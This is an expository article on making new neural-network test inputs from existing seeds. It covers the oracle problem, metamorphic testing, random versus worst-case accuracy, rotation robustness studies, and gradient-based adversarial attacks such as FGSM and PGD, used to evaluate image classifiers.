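# Generating New Test Data for Neural Networks from an Existing Test Set

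## Test sets, seeds and the problem of labels

Test input generation for neural networks makes new test cases out of old ones. A tester takes an input whose correct answer is known, such as a photograph labelled "dog", changes it (darkens it, tilts it, adds a faint pattern of noise) and checks whether the network still answers "dog". Software engineers do this mostly to find out how a network performs under conditions missing from its test data, and security researchers do it to find out what an attacker could achieve. Most of the work is recent, although the idea of deriving one test from another goes back at least to 1998. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) surveyed the testing of machine learning in general and found that 85% of the papers had appeared since 2016.

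A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the function and adjusts those values until the outputs mostly match the labels. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, 784 numbers in all, and returns ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is its prediction. The code contains no explicit rules for recognizing a 7, so a programmer can't find the classifier's mistakes by reading it.

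Developers therefore hold back part of the labelled data as a test set and count. For a test set of $m$ inputs, Zhang and colleagues define the accuracy as the share that the network gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } h(x_i) = y_i}{m}$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the network's prediction for input $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the correct label. What the developer really wants is the probability that the network will be right on an input it meets later. The test-set figure is an estimate of that probability, and it is only as good as the sample behind it.

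Large, representative test sets with correct labels are "often unfeasible or extremely onerous" to obtain, according to Riccio and Tonella (2022) in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, and companies commonly pay outside firms to label data by hand. Rare conditions are especially hard to test. Suppose, as an invented example, that one road scene in 10,000 has a white truck against a bright sky. A random test set of 10,000 scenes then has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one and the network gets it wrong, accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Such scenes still matter. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, cite a Tesla crash in which the system missed a white truck because of the bright sky.

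Collecting more test data quickly becomes expensive. If a network makes no mistakes on $n$ independent test inputs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $p$ only when $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, this requires about 30,000 labelled inputs and no mistakes. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images.

### The common procedure

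Generation is a way to get more tests without paying for more labels. The existing input is the *seed*, and the procedure that turns seeds into new inputs is the *generator*. A *failure* is a generated input on which the network's output differs from the expected one. Tools vary a good deal in how they make the change, but most of them follow the same loop:

1. Choose seeds that the network classifies correctly.
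2. Change each seed with the generator, once or many times.
3. Run the network on every new input.
4. Compare its prediction with the seed's label.
5. Record a mismatch as a failure. Otherwise discard the input, or keep it as the starting point for another change.

The first step matters because a mismatch on a seed that the network already got wrong would reveal nothing about the change. Mzoughi and colleagues, who compared four generators, drew ten separate groups of 100 images from each test set and admitted only images that the network under test classified correctly. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) sets a higher bar: a seed must also pass fixed requirements on the network's confidence and on its margin, the lead of the top class over its rivals. That screens out inputs on which almost any disturbance would tip the answer. (Which of the remaining seeds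 deserve the most effort is a separate matter, which coverage-guided tools take up.)

Seeds also limit what the tester can find. Riccio and Tonella point out that methods which make small pixel changes can stay close to their seeds and leave large regions of valid inputs untested. If a test set of street scenes has no cyclists, darkening, tilting or adding noise to the images will not produce one. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism of pixel-level tools. This limitation is one reason some researchers have moved to generative models.

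### The oracle problem

Step 4 hides the main difficulty. A new image comes with no label, so against what should the tester compare the prediction?

Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck for ordinary programs too, because nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had not settled how to check the outputs. The last resort, when no automatic method works, is for a person to check each result, which is slow and costs money. A classifier needs this human check from the start, because no specification defines "dog" in terms of pixel values, and if one existed there would be little need to train a network.

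The usual way round is an assumption. The tester starts from a seed whose label is known, makes only a small change, and takes it that the label stays put. In symbols, if $c(x)$ is the true label of seed $x$ and $x'$ is the generated input, the assumption reads

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; c(x') = c(x)$$

where the left side measures the distance between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the tester allows. The choice of $p$ fixes the kind of distance: with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean one, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel.

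There is some evidence that very small changes to an image preserve its label. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, build on an observation by Yang and colleagues that in real image collections, images with different true labels lay at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ was normally three to seven times the $\epsilon$ used in robustness studies. A change of size $\epsilon$ therefore leaves an image far from the nearest image of another class in the collection. But the measurement covers only images already collected, and it does not support generators that make larger changes. A slight rotation can move an image a long way in pixel distance without changing its label, and a short extra stroke can turn one digit into another.

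A generated input can fail in two ways. First, it may no longer be a *valid input*, which Riccio and Tonella define as one to which a person can confidently give a label from the task's domain. An ordinary program can guard against invalid inputs, as a square-root function does when it raises an error on a negative number. A classifier of animal photographs has no such guard and will return the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. Second, the input may stay valid but need a new label, so a tester who still expects the original label will count the network's correct answer as an error. Label preservation rules out this second problem, but Riccio and Tonella found that generated inputs do not always preserve their labels.

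So a mismatch is evidence of an error, and the strength of that evidence depends on the generator. Zhang and colleagues describe false alarms as rare in testing ordinary software but prevalent in testing machine learning, which they attribute to the lack of reliable oracles. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation* accordingly treats a changed prediction as a testing signal rather than a definite error.

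### Metamorphic relations

The small-change assumption is a special case of an older, more general technique. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) noticed that testers threw away every test a program passed, and argued that those tests still held useful information. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. On a large map, nobody can check its answer by hand. But the shortest route back must have the same length, so the tester can swap the start and destination, run the program again, and compare the lengths. If they differ, the program has a bug, which the tester can detect without knowing the true shortest route.

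Another of their examples comes very close to working from seeds. A search program with a planted bug correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, so the test passes. Chen and colleagues then derive two new tests from it by searching for its neighbours, 18 and 40, and the program reports both as absent.

A *metamorphic relation* is a known relation between the outputs for related inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the sine function. Since $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, a program that returns different values for the two has an error, whatever the correct value is. For a classifier $h$ and a change $T$ that should not affect the class, the relation is normally $h(T(x)) = h(x)$. A relation can also require the outputs to differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of a classifier for images of biological cells in which the testers added artificial mitochondria to the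 image and looked for an easily identified change in the result.

Because a relation compares two outputs with each other, it works on unlabelled inputs, including those that arrive after the system has gone into service. However, it gives only a partial check. If the relation is broken, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but we can't tell which unless the seed was correctly classified, in which case the new output is wrong. A relation that holds is weaker evidence, since two matching outputs may both be wrong. Relations for neural networks have a further weakness because they depend on judgement, whereas the sine identity is a theorem. Somebody has to decide whether a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after a 20-degree turn and some blur, and has to do so for every kind and strength of change.

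### White-box and black-box access

Generators also differ in how much of the network they use. With *white-box* access, the tester can read the network's internals, such as how strongly each unit responds to an input, and calculate how to change each pixel to push the output towards a mistake. With *black-box* access, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines these terms by what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing about the system. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the trained values.

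Researchers who test networks define "black-box" a little differently. Riccio and Tonella count a tool as black-box even when it uses the full list of class scores, which gives it much more information than the label alone. Anyone who compares two "black-box" results should check whether each tool had the scores or only the label.

White-box access gives the search more information but ties the tool to the kind of network it was built for. When Mzoughi and colleagues adapted DeepHunter, a white-box generator, to a newer image classifier, they had to rewrite the part that records internal activity and skip some of the layers. Black-box tools are easier to move between networks, and they are the only option when the developer gives an outside tester only a query interface.

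### Reliability and robustness

A count of failures can serve as evidence for both reliability and robustness, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. *Reliability* concerns how often a system fails in its expected use, while *robustness* concerns whether it still performs well when inputs change. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines reliability as performance without failure for a given time under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance across a variety of circumstances, including unplanned uses.

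Zhao and colleagues give reliability a formula. They define the probability of misclassification per input as

$$\lambda = \int \mathbb{I}_{\{x \text{ causes a misclassification}\}}(x)\; Op(x)\, dx$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for an input that the network gets wrong and 0 for any other, and $Op(x)$ is the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. Every possible mistake counts, in proportion to how often its input turns up. Robustness in its plainest form has no such weights. It requires that all inputs within a small distance of a given input receive the same prediction. (Zhang and colleagues use a looser version, the drop in accuracy once something disturbs the system.)

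Neither property guarantees the other. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input. It is useless but perfectly robust, because no change to the input can alter its output. Conversely, a network may fail on a particular pattern of noise that no camera produces. The operational profile there is close to zero, so the weakness adds almost nothing to $\lambda$ unless somebody produces the pattern on purpose.

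Ordinary test accuracy measures reliability only if the test set represents the data the model will receive in use. Zhao and colleagues warn that it often does not, because developers like to collect balanced data. For example, a digit classifier may be tested on equal numbers of every digit and then used to read price tags, which contain many nines.

### Two failure rates

Even for one generator and one network, "the failure rate" can mean either the share of generated inputs that fail or the share of seeds with at least one failing variant. In an invented example, a tester picks 100 seeds and makes 20 variants of each, for 2,000 generated inputs. The network fails on 120 of them, which come from 72 different seeds. The failure rate is 6% if the tester counts inputs and 72% if the tester counts seeds.

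| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds with at least one failure | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Generated inputs that fail | 120 / 2,000 | 6% |

Both figures are correct. The first suits somebody worried about an attacker, who can try all 20 variants and needs only one to work. The second is closer to what a user would experience if such variants arrived at random, but it estimates reliability only if the generator produces each kind of change about as often as it occurs in real use.

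The per-seed rate also depends heavily on the number of variants generated per seed, and means very little without that number. If every variant had an independent 6% chance of failing, the expected share of broken seeds with 20 variants each would be $1 - 0.94^{20}$, or 71%, almost exactly the figure in the example. With the same network and generator, it would be 27% with 5 variants per seed and over 99% with 100. The rate also depends on how the failures cluster. If the same 120 failures all came from six seeds whose variants all failed, the per-seed rate would be only 6%.

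Real results show gaps this wide. Mzoughi and colleagues measured both rates, calling the rate per seed the defect detection rate and the rate per generated input the attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, DeepHunter found failures from 72.04% of the seeds, but only 5.97% of its generated inputs caused a failure. For AdvGAN, which produces its change in a single pass, both rates were 83.8%, as they must be when each seed gets one variant. SinVAD, which makes its images with a generative model, had a lower rate per seed (52.3%) than per input (80.2%) on the same photographs. That cannot happen if every seed gets the same number of variants, so some seeds must have contributed far more inputs than others.

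Both rates also include every failure the generator reports, whether or not the input is valid. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, SinVAD scored 100% on both, but Mzoughi and colleagues found that it had produced invalid inputs, some of them plain black images.

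## How the generator decides what a new test represents

The designer of a generator chooses which changes it may make to an existing test and how it picks among them, and interpreting a failure requires knowing both. The allowed changes might be all rotations up to 30 degrees, or all noise that changes no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. The generator can pick changes at random or according to how likely they are to occur when the network is in use, or it can search for one that makes the network fail.

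Drawing at random and drawing by likelihood both lead to an average. Write $T(x,a)$ for seed $x$ after change $a$, and $q$ for the probability distribution from which the generator draws $a$. The tester then measures

$$\text{average accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\big[\mathbb{I}\{h(T(x,a)) = c(x)\}\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the prediction matches the seed's true label and 0 otherwise. A search replaces the average over changes with the minimum over the whole allowed set $A$:

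$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{a \in A}\, \mathbb{I}\{h(T(x,a)) = c(x)\}\Big]$$

A seed now counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every allowed change. Most searches can't try them all, so in practice *robust accuracy* is the share of seeds that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest change the search found.

True robust accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy for the same set of changes, because a minimum can't exceed an average. If an exhaustive search shows that the network classifies 90% of seeds correctly under every change, it will score at least 90% on any mixture of those changes that users produce. A lower bound of 0%, however, is compatible with an average of 10% or 99.9%. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) claims that the presence of adversarial inputs gives no insight into performance on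 natural ones. That is fair when the lower bound is near zero, but too strong as a general rule.

The kind of change and the rule for picking it can vary separately:

| | Drawn at random | Chosen to cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Grain from a camera sensor | A pattern computed by an attacker who can edit the file |
| Rotation | A camera held slightly crooked | For each photograph, the angle at which the network goes wrong |

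Most discussion concerns random rotation, as an example of *natural variation* (change that occurs in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause an error), and searched noise, as an example of an attack. Researchers also use searched rotation and random noise. For example, *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) tests systems that outline defects in photographs of objects, and searches for the rotation, hue and colour saturation that most reduce performance on each image.

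### One set of images, three accuracies

An invented example shows how much the picking rule matters. Suppose a generator rotates each of 100 seeds by every whole number of degrees from −15 to 15, which makes 31 versions of each seed, including the unrotated one, and 3,100 images in all. Suppose also that the network fails on exactly 2 of the 31 versions of every seed.

A tester who draws angles at random will measure an accuracy of 29/31, or 93.5%, which is the figure for a random tilt. A tester who searches all 31 angles will find a failure for every seed and report 0%, which is the figure for somebody free to choose the angle. The network and images are the same, but the two figures measure different things, as the failure rates per input and per seed did.

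A third tester, who samples angles according to how often they occur in real photographs, may get a different accuracy from the first two. If the network fails at tilts of 14 and 15 degrees and no others, and only one real photograph in 200 has such a tilt, its accuracy in use is 99.5%.

Real networks can have gaps this wide. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 trained networks under random noise and under attack. On images it had classified correctly without noise, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier stayed correct under 97.64% of random noise patterns. Its accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was 0.0%.

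Training on images with random noise raised the first figure to 99.12% but left the second at 0.0%, so it didn't help against the strongest attacks. Training on attacked images helped with both random noise and attacks, raising the figures to 99.63% and 46.34%, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 94.85% to 83.83%.

Choosing values at random still requires choosing a distribution, and that choice can change the test results. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the noise level at 0.08, the ordinary network scored 76.19% with noise drawn from a uniform distribution and 61.88% with noise drawn from a Gaussian one. Similarly, drawing angles uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees assumes that photographers tilt the camera by 29 degrees as often as by 1 degree, which few testers check. This assumption matters if, as Mzoughi and colleagues hold, a test's relevance is directly proportional to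 the likelihood of its scenario.

### The rotation experiments

In the early years of this research, one could suspect that networks failed only on contrived noise, and so only when somebody attacked them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested that suspicion with changes that any camera might produce. They rotated each image about its centre by an angle $\theta$ and then shifted it by $\delta u$ pixels sideways and $\delta v$ pixels vertically. A pixel at $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, therefore moved to $(u',v')$, where

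$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The search allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only three numbers define each change, so a nearly exhaustive search is practical. The grid had 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, for 775 combinations. A "worst-of-$k$" rule falls between one random draw and the full grid. It draws $k$ random changes and keeps the one on which the network performs worst. With $k = 10$, standard networks scored as follows.

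| Data | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

Rotation alone caused much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 75.36% at a random angle and 24.71% at the worst one. Rotating an image cuts off its corners. To check whether this explained the failures, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained and tested on images with a wide black border, which kept the whole picture in view. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid was still only 6.55%.

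The result also depended on how well the search worked. Testers usually find harmful pixel noise by following the slope of the network's error. When this method was used to find rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 62.69%, slightly higher than with a single random change. Plots of the error against angle and shift showed many small peaks where such a search gets stuck. A tester using only this method would have reported a robust accuracy of 63% for a network whose accuracy on the grid was below 3%.

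Both choices also affected how much a remedy seemed to help. When the researchers added random rotations and shifts to the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy under a random change rose from 60.93% to 90.92%, close to the score on unchanged images, but the grid search still brought it down to 58.90%. On ImageNet, the same remedy raised accuracy under the grid search by less than two percentage points. An MNIST network trained to resist pixel noise was less accurate than the standard one on the grid of combined rotations and shifts, scoring 1.20% against 26.02%.

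Engstrom and colleagues concluded that such failures should worry people outside security too. The column for one random change supports this conclusion: the 32-point drop on CIFAR-10 happens without anyone choosing the angle, so it is a reliability problem, at least if users tilt their cameras that far. The 2.80% figure doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because reaching it requires a person or program to try hundreds of combinations on each image.

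### Strong and weak seeds

If failures were spread evenly over the seeds, the probability that a CIFAR-10 image had no failures in ten random changes would be $0.6093^{10}$, or 0.7%. The measured figure was 20.13%, so failures must cluster on some seeds.

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) measured this clustering in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They drew random variants ("neighbours") of every seed from the same ranges of rotation and shift, and defined a seed's *neighbour accuracy* as the share of correct predictions among the seed and its neighbours. One photograph of a bird scored 0.49, and the network assigned it to other classes as the picture turned. Another bird from the same test set scored 1. Across the CIFAR-10 test set, 42% of seeds scored below 0.75 and 20% scored below 0.50.

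Every seed in the invented example was equally weak, but the images in these data vary. The average is about 70%, with a large group of images that hardly ever fail and a smaller group that fail on most tilts. The weakness also seems to come partly from the image itself, since for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the three networks that Zhong and colleagues trained.

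They used the pattern to find weak seeds without labels. If $p_i$ is the share of a seed's variants that the network assigns to class $i$, then $\sum_i p_i^2$ equals 1 when all variants get the same class, and falls as the predictions spread across classes. With only 15 variants per image, this index identified the seeds below 0.75 with an average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 100% is best) of 96.5%. The score fell to 72.9% for the seeds below 0.50. The method misses seeds whose variants all get the same wrong class, because their index is also 1.

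Zhong and colleagues also added artificial rain and fog to driving-simulator scenes and fed the altered scenes to networks that predict a steering angle. Of the clear scenes that the network handled correctly, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75.

### Larger models and redesigned networks

One hope was that networks trained on billions of images would learn to ignore such changes. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation* by moving a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel photograph, which imitates a camera turning very slightly. For each shift size, they compared random shifts with shifts chosen by an adversary and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, open-CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, predicted the same class in 90.54% of random cases, but for only 65.25% of images when the adversary chose the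 shift. DINOv2, another large image model, scored 95.87% and 84.16%. How the shifts were chosen therefore still mattered a great deal for large models in 2024. These shifts are milder than a 30-degree rotation, so the figures can't show how far networks have improved since 2017.

Others have redesigned the network instead. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested every shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction. The worst one reduced the accuracy of two standard models by 25% and 14%, and that of the redesigned versions by 2% or less. However, these shifts were cyclic, meaning that pixels leaving the image on the right come back on the left, which doesn't happen when a real camera moves. Shifman and Weiss had already tested a network that is provably invariant to cyclic shifts. With a realistic shift of a single pixel, an adversary could still change the network's internal representation of about one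 image in ten enough that its closest match became a different photograph. Test results can therefore depend on which kind of shift is used. Improvements on shifts also don't necessarily extend to other changes. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a design that made networks more robust to shifts did not make them more robust to rotation or scaling.

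A search can show that a failure exists, but finding none proves little unless the search was exhaustive. Certification proves mathematically that no change in the allowed set alters the network's answer. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applied it to a network that judges whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. The method certified 16% of test images against camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1 degree. Whether a remaining image has a failure is unknown until a search finds one, because the method's bounds can be too loose to prove that none exists.

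### How the literature sorts generators

Surveys rarely use the two choices to classify generators, so their categories disagree. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey divides test inputs into adversarial and natural. Adversarial inputs are altered versions of original inputs and may seldom occur in practice, while natural inputs belong to the data distribution of a real application. The first definition concerns how an input was made and the second concerns whether it fits that distribution, so a slightly tilted photograph satisfies both. The survey's list of natural generators includes DeepTest, which runs a greedy search over nine realistic changes such as rain, fog and blur. It also includes DeepBillboard. Billboards are common along roads, but DeepBillboard designs their images specifically to make self-driving cars steer wrongly.

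Riccio and Tonella sort generators by what each one manipulates. Raw input manipulation changes pixels directly. Generative models (networks that have learned to produce images like those in a collection) change a compact numerical code and turn the result back into an image. Model-based manipulation changes a description of the subject. Their example, DeepJanus, converts a handwritten digit into a line drawing, moves the drawing's control points and renders it again. These categories describe well how a generator makes a change, but not how it chooses which change to make. Attackers, for example, can search a generative model's numerical code as readily as they search pixels.

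Even so, Riccio and Tonella link raw manipulation with malicious attackers, arguing that such corruptions rarely occur in the real world unless a camera malfunctions. They therefore disagree with Zhang and colleagues about DeepXplore, an early generator that can brighten or darken a whole image to simulate different lighting. Zhang and colleagues list it among the generators of natural inputs, while Riccio and Tonella group it with those that mainly simulate attacks. Zhang and colleagues are right about the kind of change, since uniform changes in brightness happen every evening. But DeepXplore chooses its settings by searching for ones that make networks fail while exercising as many of their internal units as possible, which supports Riccio and Tonella's classification.

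Zhong and colleagues use their own three groups: adversarial inputs within a small pixel distance, natural variations, and images from generative adversarial networks (GANs). Rain added by a GAN fits both the second and third groups, and random sensor noise within the pixel limit counts as adversarial even though nobody chose it. The simpler split between attacks and natural conditions is still in use. *RESBev* (2026), a method for making the perception of self-driving cars more robust, is tested against three pixel attacks and against conditions such as fog, snow, darkness and camera failure. The tests don't include fog chosen to do the most harm.

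### Is intent a property of the input?

For rotations, "adversarial" doesn't work as a label attached to an image, although all these schemes treat it as one. In the invented example, a random draw and a deliberate search can produce the same file, so inspecting the file can't show which rule produced it. No angles are inherently adversarial either. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* found that the worst angles varied from image to image and were spread almost evenly over the full range.

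Part of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "adversarial". Engstrom and colleagues call an image an adversarial example if it looks like its seed but the classifier gives it a different label. Nobody's purpose matters under that definition, and the same image may stop qualifying when the developer retrains the network. In security, whether an input is adversarial depends on its history, specifically whether somebody chose it because it makes the network fail.

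Intent depends on how an input was chosen, and the input itself only sometimes carries evidence of that. The evidence is strongest for pixel noise. In the *PRBench* results, about 90% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly kept their label under at least 99% of random noise patterns, yet the attack succeeded on every image. A search caused a failure about 42 times as often as a random draw did, assuming both worked within the same limit, so anyone who found such a rare pattern in an uploaded photograph would have good reason to suspect a search. For rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, the ratio was only 2.5 (97.2% against 39.1%), so a misclassified tilted photograph is hardly evidence of a search. The tester therefore has to record how each input was chosen, because often nobody can recover this from the images later.

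Worst-case results matter even when there is no attacker. A car approaching a road sign photographs it dozens of times from slightly different angles, and each frame is another chance for the network to fail. If it fails at 2 of 31 angles, thirty independent frames would include at least one failure 86% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, excludes attackers and finds that ordinary spatial changes and resizing can account for most of the risk of rare, severe failures.

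## The worst-case view: searching for an attack near each seed

Security researchers treat a seed as the centre of a region in which the network should never change its answer. If people can't tell a photograph of a dog from an altered copy, a network that calls the copy a truck is wrong, and one such copy proves that the network isn't robust at that seed. Even a copy that would almost never occur by chance counts, because an attacker can make it on purpose.

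Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based on the precision of digital images. These images often store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and lose anything finer. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than one step, since the camera would have discarded them.

### The permitted region

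A program needs an exact boundary for the region, and most image studies set it with the maximum norm. With colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image $x'$ is in the region around seed $x$ if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. Every value may change at once, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness steps, about 3% of the full range. The argument from precision can't justify this budget because it only covers changes smaller than one step. The case for 8/255 is that people won't notice the change, or at least won't change their minds about the label. On MNIST, researchers allow as much as 0.3, because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper and people can read a digit through a lot of grey.

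Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search for a failure as a maximization problem. The attacker maximizes the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The attacker looks for

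$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\theta$ stands for the network's trained values, which stay fixed during the attack. *Adversarial training* uses the same search to build a more robust network, by adjusting $\theta$ to make the worst loss small:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

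This formulation appealed to Mądry and colleagues because a small enough maximum loss guarantees that no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the loss stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69, throughout the region, the correct class always has more than half of the probability. For large networks, the exact maximum is normally infeasible to compute, so testers search for a high loss and hope that it is close to the maximum.

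### How invisible changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a search can succeed. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "dog" if the total is above zero.

To lower the score, an attacker reduces each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change lowers the score by only about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push in the same direction, so the total shift is

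$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

A photograph that scored 0.6 now scores −0.36, and the classifier no longer answers "dog", although no single value has moved visibly.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.017, about 1/35 of the shift needed to bring it from 0.6 to zero. This matches the earlier comparison of random noise with attacks, in which an ordinary network withstood nearly all noise patterns but no attacks.

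For weights of average size $m$ and an image with $n$ values, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the size of the image while the largest change to any one value stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

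Later measurements contradict part of that explanation. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were right, a seed and its attacked copy should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The arithmetic above still shows how thousands of tiny changes can combine, but it is a poor model of what happens inside a deep network.

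### Gradient attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack on real networks, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). A deep network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attack uses the gradient of the loss, which contains one number per input value and measures how quickly the loss rises as that value rises. The attack takes these steps:

1. Run the seed through the network and calculate the loss for the correct label.
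2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient for every input value. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network.
3. Add $\epsilon$ to each value with a positive gradient and subtract $\epsilon$ from each value with a negative one.
4. Bring any value outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and run the network on the result.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

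With a budget of 0.25, this single step made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack finds the best possible change for a two-class linear classifier, but for a deep network, the gradient at the seed can poorly predict the loss at the edge of the region, where this attack puts every value.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

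$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the region back to its edge. For example, if a colour value is 100 in the seed and the budget is 8 brightness levels, it may range from 92 to 108. If the search starts at 105 with a step size of 2 and the gradient is positive twice in a row, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The search usually begins at a random point in the region, and testers can restart it from other points in case it gets stuck.

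Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to train a CIFAR-10 network and to test it. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. All three attacks had the same budget, so the 10-point drop from FGSM to 20-step PGD comes entirely from better searching.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would find much worse failures. The conjecture has held up well for their own network, whose released version still had 44.04% accuracy under a much stronger set of attacks in 2020, but it did not hold for many later defences.

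### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

A search that misses failures makes robust accuracy look too high. Mądry and colleagues give the example of Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The 70% must therefore have come from a weak attack, and they had used only FGSM.

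Some defences obstruct the search for failures without removing them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that the scale of a network's class scores can have this effect. Suppose the correct class leads a single rival by 5 points, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it increases the lead to 500 points. The probability of an error is then so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero too. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and a tester who relies on it will report that the network is robust.

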